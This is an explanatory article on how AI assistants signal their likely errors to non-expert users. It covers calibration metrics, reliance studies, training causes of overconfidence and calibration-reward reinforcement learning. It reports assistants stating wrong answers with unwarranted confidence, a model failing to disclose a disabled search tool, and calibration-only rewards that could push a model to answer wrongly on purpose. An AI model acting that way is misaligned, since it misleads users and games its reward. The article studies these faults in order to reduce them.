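# Training AI assistants to flag their own likely errors to non-expert users

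## What an error flag has to do to help a lay user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions in fluent prose, and some of those answers are wrong. An error flag is any signal from an assistant that a particular answer, or part of it, may be wrong. It can be a percentage, a hedged sentence, a critique the model writes of its own answer, a source to open, or a suggestion to check a specific point. Developers can train a model to produce these signals or build them into the product around it. Flags matter most for lay users, who lack the expertise to judge an answer on its content.

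Suppose a patient asks an assistant for the recommended oral dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The assistant replies that a typical starting dose is 500 mg twice daily and the usual maintenance dose is 1,000 to 2,000 mg twice daily, then advises consulting a healthcare professional. Warren, Eser and colleagues wrote this reply for an experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), along with a correct version that starts at 100 mg. The US prescribing label in Bryant Ranch Prepack's *Labetalol HCl Tablets* (2026) also gives a starting dose of 100 mg twice daily, with a usual maintenance dose of 200 to 400 mg twice daily. The wrong reply therefore starts the patient on five times the right dose. An overdose makes blood pressure drop too far and sometimes slows the heartbeat too much.

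The patient has no way to notice the error, because the two replies differ only in their numbers, and a person who knew the right numbers would not have asked. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot reply each, on labetalol, plant care or a simple physics problem, and asked them to rate how accurate it seemed on a five-point scale. The correct replies averaged 3.78 and the incorrect ones 3.63.

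Real assistants make mistakes of this kind. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* describes the Chinese assistant Doubao advising a two-hour gap between the HIV drug rilpivirine and antacids, when clinical guidelines require four hours. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* found that chatbots' dosing advice for elderly patients got worse as kidney function declined and the number of medicines rose, even though these patients have the most reason to ask.

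### From detection to decision

For a flag to help the labetalol patient, six things have to happen in a row.

1. The model, or software around it, detects that the dose is doubtful. Something measurable has to differ between this answer and a right one.
2. The assistant puts that doubt on the screen, ideally next to the dose and not next to the answer as a whole.
3. The patient notices it.
4. The patient understands it and believes it. This can fail in odd ways: one person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed took a high confidence rating to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer.
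5. The patient acts, by opening the drug's label, say, or phoning a pharmacist.
6. The check turns up the right dose, and the patient goes by that one.

If any step fails, the patient is left with the wrong dose. The advice to consult a professional in the two labetalol replies fails at the first step. It appears with both the right dose and the wrong one, so the patient cannot use it to tell which dose the reply shows.

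Two groups of researchers mostly study different ends of this chain. Machine learning researchers measure detection by comparing a model's signals with an answer key, which requires no users. Human-computer interaction researchers measure how people respond to a signal, often by fixing the signal in advance or simulating the AI. A good result at one end is little evidence of a good result at the other, because users may ignore an accurate flag or be harmed by following one that marks the wrong answers.

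### Measuring the signal

The most studied signal is verbalized confidence, which is the model's statement, in numbers or words, of how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model gives 70% confidence to a hundred answers and about seventy are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Discrimination is a separate property. It is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the signal's average level.

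Three hypothetical models show the difference between calibration (confidence that matches accuracy) and discrimination (higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones). Each answers the same 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The flat model assigns 80% confidence to every answer. The sorting model assigns 95% to 800 answers, of which 760 are right, and 20% to the other 200, of which 40 are right. The overconfident model sorts the answers into the same two groups but assigns them 99% and 90%.

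| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 80% always | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Sorting | 95% or 20% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Overconfident | 99% or 90% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For the overconfident model, the gap is 4 points in the large group (99% stated, 95% right) and 70 points in the small one (90% stated, 20% right), which gives an ECE of 0.17.

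The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The flat model scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on each of its 800 right answers and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on each of its 200 wrong ones, for a mean of 0.16.

The last column gives the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, counting ties as half. Papers usually call this AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

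The flat model is perfectly calibrated but useless as a warning, because it would give the same 80% for the right labetalol dose and the wrong one. With the sorting model, a developer could flag every answer at 20%, and 160 of the 200 flags would mark real errors. The overconfident model sorts the answers the same way, so it would support the same flag, but a reader who sees its raw "90%" has no reason to check anything. Discrimination therefore limits how good a flag can be, while calibration determines whether a reader can trust the number as stated. The Brier score depends on both, so it is a fair overall grade but doesn't show which of the two is poor. It rates the flat model and the overconfident model almost equally, though only the overconfident model could be fixed by correcting its scale.

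### Rare errors and false alarms

Even a signal that distinguishes wrong answers from right ones well can produce flags that are mostly false. In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Its flag marks 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. That makes 70 flags on wrong answers and 90 on right ones, so 44% of the 160 flags are correct.

If users check 30% of the flagged answers and find the error in 60% of the wrong answers they check, they will check 21 of the 70 flagged errors and catch about 13. So even though the flag detects 70% of errors, users catch only about 13% of all errors.

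The product of the three rates (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6) also shows which improvement would help more. A perfect detector would flag all 100 errors and raise the number caught from 13 to 18. Getting users to check 60% of flagged answers would raise it to 25, even with the same detector.

Suppose next that the developer releases a better model, with only 20 wrong answers in 1,000, and that the flag works exactly as well as before. It marks 14 of the wrong answers and 98 of the 980 right ones. Of those 112 flags, 12.5% are deserved. The general formula, with e for the error rate, h for the share of wrong answers that get a flag and f for the share of right answers that get one, is:

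share of flags deserved = e·h / (e·h + (1 − e)·f)

As e shrinks, false alarms make up more of the denominator. Users of the older model made about four checks for every error they caught. Users of the better one make about thirteen, assuming they keep checking at the same rate after seven in eight flags have proved false. To make 44% of flags correct again, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1.8% without missing any more errors. That may be difficult, because the errors a better model still makes could well be the ones where its output shows no sign of uncertainty.

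Checking can also mislead users into dropping right answers. Suppose this happens in one of every ten checks on a right answer. With the older model, users lose about 3 right answers and catch about 13 errors, so the flag helps overall. With the better model, they again lose about 3 but catch only 2.5, so the flag does slightly more harm than good.

Users are still better off with the better model, because they end up with far fewer wrong answers in total. But useful flagging is harder with better models. A flag that helped users of last year's model may not help users of this year's, even if its detection rate is the same.

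### What user studies measure

Researchers who show people error flags can measure several outcomes. They can ask for ratings of trust or perceived accuracy. They can record reliance, meaning whether the person's final answer follows the assistant's. They can log verification, meaning checks against something outside the answer, such as clicks on sources and web searches. They can also score the person's final answer as right or wrong.

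Trust is the easiest measure to collect but the furthest from the user's decision. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat trust as a psychological state and overreliance as a behavior, and they stress that the relationship between the two is not linear. People also rely on a system because they want to save time or effort. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add that people can trust a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

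Overreliance is accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its answer when it is right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as understudied and potentially as harmful as overreliance. For example, an assistant might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user who sees no error flags might accept 76 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Overreliance is then 80% (16 of 20) and underreliance is 5% (4 of 80). The user ends up right on 80 questions, 76 by accepting right answers and 4 by rejecting wrong ones.

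Now a flag makes the same user warier of every answer. The user accepts 64 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Underreliance rises from 5% to 20%, and the user is now right on only 72 questions. A paper could still report progress, because agreement with the assistant falls from 92 answers to 76 and overreliance falls from 80% to 60%. Lower trust is a success only if the user loses trust mainly in the wrong answers.

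It therefore matters whether a study reports both overreliance and underreliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, chosen because they used objective measures of whether people relied on AI when they should. Thirteen measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. A warning can easily reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance, so a study that reports only overreliance will make any sufficiently alarming flag look good.

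Rates from different studies are also hard to compare, because researchers count different cases. Some count every wrong answer that a person accepts. Others record the person's own answer before showing the AI's, and count only the cases where someone abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, uses the narrower count and reports overreliance of 1.7%. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses the broader count and reports that people answering medical questions accepted about half of the wrong answers when they saw no flag. The tasks and the people differed too, but much of the gap may come from the counting method. The narrower count isolates the assistant's influence better, but it fits the labetalol patient poorly, since someone who asks for a dose usually has no first answer to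 abandon.

An error flag can lower users' confidence without leading them to check more or answer more accurately. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people with no medical occupation eight hard medical questions each, along with links and a search panel. One of their designs showed a separate uncertainty figure for each step of the AI's reasoning. People who saw this design were less confident in their own answers than people who saw no uncertainty information, yet they clicked fewer links and ran fewer searches. The two groups agreed with the AI about equally often, and their accuracy did not differ significantly.

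More checking would not solve the problem either. One participant in that study reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the resulting answers, but scored 50% on two-option questions, no better than guessing.

Final accuracy comes closest to what the user wants, but it is hard to measure when errors are rare. In the invented example with 100 errors, catching 13 of them raises accuracy from 90% to 91.3%, and an experiment would need a great many answers to detect that change. Researchers get round this by making errors common. Villavicencio and colleagues, for example, made four of their eight AI answers wrong. In a set like that, 87.5% of the answers flagged in the invented example would be wrong, against 44% and 12.5% in the two deployments. Participants in such studies therefore have more reason to take warnings seriously, and a flag that works for them may still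 fail with users who see mostly false alarms.

### What experts and lay users can do with a warning

A pharmacist who reads the 500 mg reply probably doesn't need a flag. Labetalol tablets come in strengths of 100, 200 and 300 mg, and a first dose of 500 mg looks wrong to anyone who handles them. If a flag does appear, the pharmacist knows what to compare the figure with, and can easily dismiss a false alarm by remembering the correct dose.

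The patient can do none of this. A flag gives the patient a reason to doubt the dose but does not provide a better one, and a false alarm takes as much effort to resolve as a correct warning. The patient can ignore the warning, drop the answer, look the dose up, or ask someone. Dropping the answer helps only if the patient has something else to rely on. A flag is therefore much more useful to a lay user than a general warning such as "This answer may contain errors" if it identifies the doubtful part (the starting dose) and names a place where a person without training can check it, such as the dosage section of the label or a pharmacist's phone number.

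Experts can check an AI's answers more easily than lay users can, but they don't always do it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six cases that an AI model had invented, which any of them could have looked up. People who are good at a task may also be bad at using AI for it. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied teams in a question-answering game and found that how well a team answered questions did not predict how well it used its AI helpers. One strong team turned down too much good advice, one weak team took too much bad advice, and teams in the middle struck the best balance. This result may not carry over to pharmacists and patients.

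Most of the experimental evidence concerns non-experts. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or paid online workers, but these participants had little to lose. The same review describes evidence that people rely less blindly on AI when a correct answer is worth clearly more to them, so a worried patient may check more often than a paid participant does. There is less reason to expect the patient's checks to succeed more often, since being worried does not make someone better at reading a drug label.

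## Why assistants sound surer than they are

The labetalol patient reads an equally confident sentence whether the dose it gives is 100 mg or 500 mg. The two answers may differ considerably inside the model, and researchers can often measure that difference and use it to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. Users see little of this difference because developers train assistants with rewards for correct answers and pleasing prose, but rarely for admitting doubt.

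### Traces of uncertainty inside a model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. After "the usual starting dose of labetalol is", a model might assign 90% to "100", or it might split the probability among "100", "200" and "500". The simplest way to estimate whether an answer is wrong is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens and treat a low result as a warning.

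Wording distorts confidence estimates based on token probabilities. "100 mg twice a day" and "100 mg, morning and evening" mean the same thing but split the probability between them, so the probability of either wording understates the model's confidence in the dose. A popular misconception, by contrast, gets a high probability because many texts repeat it. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that token probabilities reflect how likely the text is, and that likely text can be false.

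A yes-or-no question avoids the wording problem. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a model write an answer, asked the same model whether the answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. These predictions worked well on familiar kinds of question but were less well calibrated on new ones.

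Repeated sampling needs no access to the probabilities. A developer asks the same question several times and counts how often the answers agree. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) asks each multiple-choice question ten times and calls the model "sure" if nine or ten answers are the same. For free text, the software must first identify which answers mean the same thing. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they scatter across the groups. Across 30 combinations of model and task, this measure averaged an AUROC of 0.79, against about 0.69 for scatter in the wording alone and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

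Checking whether several sampled answers agree takes several times as much computing as generating one answer, and it misses any error that the model makes every time. If a model has learned an incorrect labetalol dose of 500 mg from a bad source, ten samples will probably all give 500 mg.

A probe takes less computation to run. It is a small classifier that estimates the chance of an error from the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it writes. To build one, researchers label many answers right or wrong and fit the classifier to the activations behind them. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to mark invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote them. On long answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, their probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for the method of Farquhar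 and colleagues. A probe like this could mark the doubtful dose without flagging the rest of the reply. But someone has to label the training examples, and only people with access to the model's internals can run the probe.

### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this stage produces false statements even when every training document is true.

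Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half random errors. The model sorts the pile: any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability counts as valid, and the rest count as errors. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when it writes is tied to its error rate when it sorts:

writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid statements / plausible errors) − δ

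The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, and it is usually small after pretraining. The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for instance, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can tell the right date from wrong ones no better than chance, so its sorting error is about one half. Under the formula, its writing error is then close to 100%. A larger network would not help, because birthdays follow no pattern.

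The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives a rough estimate of the share that never appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The 2024 and 2025 versions of this theory define errors differently. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which the newer proof builds, defines truth only by the training documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 version defines errors as plausible falsehoods, which is closer to what a user cares about.

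The result also applies more to some facts than others. The starting dose of a common drug appears in many documents, so a wrong labetalol dose needs another explanation, such as a bad source or a confusion between drugs. The result applies much better to an interaction between two rarely used drugs, which, like a person's birthday, may appear in very few documents.

Making errors doesn't explain why an assistant states them so flatly, because a pretrained model can be wrong about many things and still assign sensible probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a model gives its answers and how often those answers are right. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's error was 0.007. After the later training that turned it into an assistant, the error was 0.074, about ten times larger.

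### Grading that pays for guesses

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the overconfidence on how the field grades its models. Most benchmarks, the tests used to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any answer that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

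"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. These include GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and SWE-bench, a test of programming. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains a made-up claim. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises a model's expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

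OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, among questions answered | 46% | 24% |
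| Score per 100 questions, errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score per 100 questions, errors cost 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score per 100 questions, errors cost 3 points | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions. A penalty of just 0.05 points per error would reverse their ranking. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstention, since gpt-5-thinking-mini is also newer and differs in other ways.

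Kalai and colleagues propose to charge for errors and to state the price in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering beats abstaining when:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So a model scores best by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula), and 9 points at 0.9. At the 0.9 threshold, a model with a 60% chance of giving the right labetalol dose would lose 3 points on average by answering. With a 95% chance, it would gain half a point on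 average.

Stating the threshold matters because, if the penalty were hidden, a model's score would depend on how cautious its developer had guessed it should be. When the instructions include the threshold, one model can do well at every setting by requiring more confidence before it answers as t rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. An auditor can check it by running the same questions at several thresholds and counting errors, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

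They also insist that the change has to apply to the main benchmarks. Researchers have built many special tests for hallucination (the field's word for a plausible false statement), but a developer has little reason to ship a model that does better on one of those tests and worse on ten famous leaderboards.

The argument does not fully connect grading to training. Benchmarks don't update a model's weights, but they influence which models a developer picks and which training methods it keeps. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. It is hard to say how much of the overconfidence comes from this indirect pressure, and neither the proof nor the SimpleQA comparison measures it.

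The rule is also a poor fit for error flags because it only lets a model answer or abstain. A reply that gives 100 mg and tells the patient to confirm it on the label would score the same as one that just gives 100 mg, whether or not the dose was right. For a lay user, a flagged answer may be far more useful than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, but defend them as an improvement on only right and wrong.

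Some graders have since moved toward the proposed kind of scoring. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis published *AA-Omniscience*, a knowledge test that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for abstaining, which is the rule above with t at 0.5. Only three of the models tested at launch scored above zero. In January 2026 the company added the test to its overall model ranking, so wrong guesses now lower a model's score on at least one prominent leaderboard.

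OpenAI's own products were slower to change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives SimpleQA results for two versions of GPT-5. The August 2025 version got 46% right and 49% wrong, leaving about 5% of questions unanswered. The October version, released a month after the paper, got 44% right and 52% wrong, leaving about 4% unanswered. It guessed almost as readily as o4-mini had.

### What raters and automatic checkers reward

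After pretraining, developers usually ask raters to pick the better of two replies to the same request. They train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then use its scores to train the assistant. If raters dislike hedging, the assistant learns to leave it out.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined preference data and found that people were biased against replies that express uncertainty. When the team prompted assistants to say how sure they were, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) attached confidence scores to replies and found that reward models favored high stated confidence regardless of how good the reply was.

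Even a slight rater preference for unhedged replies can push an assistant to sound too sure. Reward models typically score replies so that the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one reply to the other. If raters pick the unhedged version of otherwise identical replies 60% of the time, dropping the hedge raises the score by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. The increase is the same for right and wrong answers, so training pushes the assistant to drop the hedge in both cases.

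Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, go through a further stage of training. Developers give them mathematics and programming tasks that software can check, and reward correct results. Fan and colleagues, from two universities and Alibaba, cite three earlier studies that found models trained this way to be systematically overconfident, even though the rewards do not depend on human taste.

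It is unsurprising that assistants sound surer than they are, because their training method scores a wrong answer the same whether or not it carries a warning. In the common version that Fan and colleagues describe, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. The result determines how much more or less likely every token in that attempt becomes. If two of eight attempts are right, each of those gets +1.73. The other six each get −0.58, whether they are confident wrong answers, wrong answers with a warning, or "I don't know".

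When all eight of the model's attempts at a task fail, they get the same score, so the training signal is zero. Abstaining would be most appropriate on these tasks, but the model learns nothing from them about when to abstain. On tasks where the model sometimes succeeds, training discourages abstaining as strongly as it discourages errors.

OpenAI's early reasoning models loosely fit this account. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* describes 2025 results on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of facts about people. o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of its responses, three times the rate of the older o1. But o4-mini was also smaller than o3, and smaller models tend to know fewer facts, so training on checkable tasks cannot explain the whole increase.

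Asking such a model for a percentage gives only a coarse measure of its confidence. Fan and colleagues counted how many different confidence values models use, with a measure that gives less weight to rare values. A model that says 95% on eight answers in ten and 90% on the other two has about 1.5 effective values. All the models they tested had fewer than ten, including two trained to state calibrated confidence, and right and wrong answers often received the same percentage. A base model without reinforcement learning showed the same clustering, so that training isn't the only cause. Fan and colleagues get a finer signal by reading the probabilities of two reserved tokens, and other developers use scoring rules to train the stated number.

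### How often current assistants are wrong

Errors have become fairly rare on ordinary requests. Aigazine, an AI news site, summarizes OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model a year ago, on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access judged 0.8% of the model's claims incorrect and found at least one major error in 5.8% of its responses. The second figure matters more to someone who acts on a whole response. At that rate, the flag in the previous section's invented example would be correct only 30% of the time.

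OpenAI has since reported large relative improvements. Its GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the GPT-5.3 version on medical, legal and financial prompts, as Peters reported for the technology site The Verge in May 2026. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that, on prompts from the same three fields, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Multiplying the two percentages would not give a meaningful total, because the first is based on claims, the second is based on responses, and both come from internal tests.

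OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in September, reports that the trend continues on harder material. OpenAI had the new model reply to conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error, then counted how often the reply contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates are much higher than in everyday use.

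A model could do well on both counts by declining to answer, and neither count distinguishes a model that abstains when it should from one that gets more facts right. Another test in the same card better shows whether Astra flags its uncertainty. OpenAI gave the models tasks that needed a web search, disabled the search tool, and checked whether the final message disclosed this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so ten times as often as Astra. But a broken tool is easier to report than a half-remembered dose, because only the broken tool produces an error message.

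Anthropic's honesty evaluations cover several properties, including not guessing when confidence is low. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. Newer models are not always better, though. Developers who tried OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026 complained of more hallucination, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. They had used the model for only hours, so their impressions deserve less weight than a measured error rate.

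An average error rate can also hide how inconsistent a model is on a single question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants, and the models answered them repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

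Given four tries, the same five models could solve every family at least once, so most of their failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. Kelly and colleagues kept only seed prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, which makes the test harder than a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

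Repeated sampling can catch inconsistent errors. If a model gives the wrong count in one of four tries, that answer will differ from the other three, and a developer could use the disagreement to flag a possible error. The user of an ordinary chatbot sees only one answer, which sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

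## Training a model to state how likely it is to be right

Repeated sampling and probes can show that an answer is doubtful, but a developer has to run them alongside the assistant. A model that states its own confidence only has to write a few more words after the answer. Without training, though, those words carry little information, because models asked for a percentage mostly write 85, 90 or 95 whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers have tried to improve these estimates by showing models examples of good confidence statements and by rewarding them for accurate ones.

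### Training on constructed targets

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) ran an early version of the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on examples of the output they wanted. Each example paired an elementary mathematics problem with a confidence level based on how often GPT-3 got such problems right. The trained model was reasonably well calibrated, even on types of problem left out of the training. It could not have done this by copying how people express doubt, because GPT-3 and people find different problems hard. The researchers also showed that it was not just repeating the uncertainty in its token probabilities.

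In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used newer models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They sampled several answers to each training question, took the most common one and measured how many samples agreed with it. They then calculated how often answers with that much agreement were right and used that rate as the target confidence. For example, if answers shared by nine samples in ten are right 70% of the time, the model learns to write about 70% after such an answer. After training, the model states its confidence in a single pass, without repeated sampling.

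Training lowered GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.57 on average and raised its AUROC by 0.17 on new questions from the training subjects. The change was largest in school mathematics, where ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. For a model that states confidences of around 90%, an ECE of 0.75 means it was right less than a quarter of the time. Accuracy barely changed, so the improvement came from the stated confidence.

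Confidence targets based on agreement between repeated samples miss errors that the model makes consistently. If every sample gives the same wrong labetalol dose, that dose gets the same high target as a right dose would, so the training teaches the model to be confident in it. To correct such an error, the training has to compare each answer with the truth.

### Rewarding an accurate percentage

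Reinforcement learning makes that comparison. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which repeats the following loop over thousands of questions.

1. Software picks a question that has a known answer.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
3. The model writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, then a confidence between 0 and 1.
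4. Software checks the answer against the known one.
5. Software computes a reward from the result of the check and the stated confidence.
6. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and adjusts the model's weights, so that text like that of the better-rewarded attempts becomes more likely.

Ordinary training on checkable tasks follows the same loop without the confidence. RLCR's reward is:

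reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The first term rewards a right answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer therefore gets a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one gets −q².

Suppose that an answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

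The last form shows what the model should do. The term (q − p)² is never negative, so the average reward is highest when q equals p, and its value there is p². With p = 0.6, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.2375 |

Raising the confidence from 0.60 to 0.95 raises the model's score by about 0.16 when it is right and lowers it by about 0.54 when it is wrong. Since the model is wrong four times in ten, exaggerating lowers its average score.

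The value at the peak, p², rises with p, so a model that states its confidence accurately always earns more on average by giving the answer most likely to be right. This would not hold if the reward were for calibration alone, with only the Brier term. An accurately stated 60% would then earn −0.24 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would earn 0, so the model would do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could push larger models toward this behavior.

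Only some proper scoring rules (rules under which stating the true probability gives the highest expected score) can replace the Brier term. Logarithmic scoring gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated probability of being right. If the model also gets 1 for a right answer, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, scores 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores higher, at 0. The logarithm has no lower bound, so its penalties can outweigh any fixed reward for being right. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded scoring rules avoid the problem if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

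The update step shows how this changes what the model learns. In the previous section's example, two of eight attempts at a question are right, and ordinary training treats all six wrong attempts the same. Now suppose that one right attempt and three wrong ones state 90%, and the others state 30%. Standardizing the rewards in the same way as before gives:

| Attempt | RLCR reward | Update with RLCR | Update with correctness only |
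| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, 90% | 0.99 | +1.85 | +1.73 |
| Right, 30% | 0.51 | +1.07 | +1.73 |
| Wrong, 30% | −0.09 | +0.10 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, 90% | −0.81 | −1.07 | −0.58 |

RLCR discourages confident errors but has little effect on hesitant ones. If all eight attempts at a question are wrong, the model learns nothing from ordinary training, but RLCR still favors the attempts with lower confidence.

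### One number for every level of caution

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same reward from the penalty rule for guessing that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Imagine a product that shows an answer only if its stated confidence reaches a threshold t, which each user sets. Wu and colleagues rescale the penalty rule so that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and a withheld one scores 2t − 1. They then average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The product shows the answer at every threshold below q and withholds it at every threshold above, so the averages are:

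right answer: q + ∫ (2t − 1) dt from q to 1 = 2q − q²

wrong answer: −q + ∫ (2t − 1) dt from q to 1 = −q²

These are RLCR's rewards, because 1 − (1 − q)² equals 2q − q². A model trained this way does well on average across users who tolerate many errors and users who tolerate almost none. A nervous patient and a casual trivia player could use the same model with different cutoffs.

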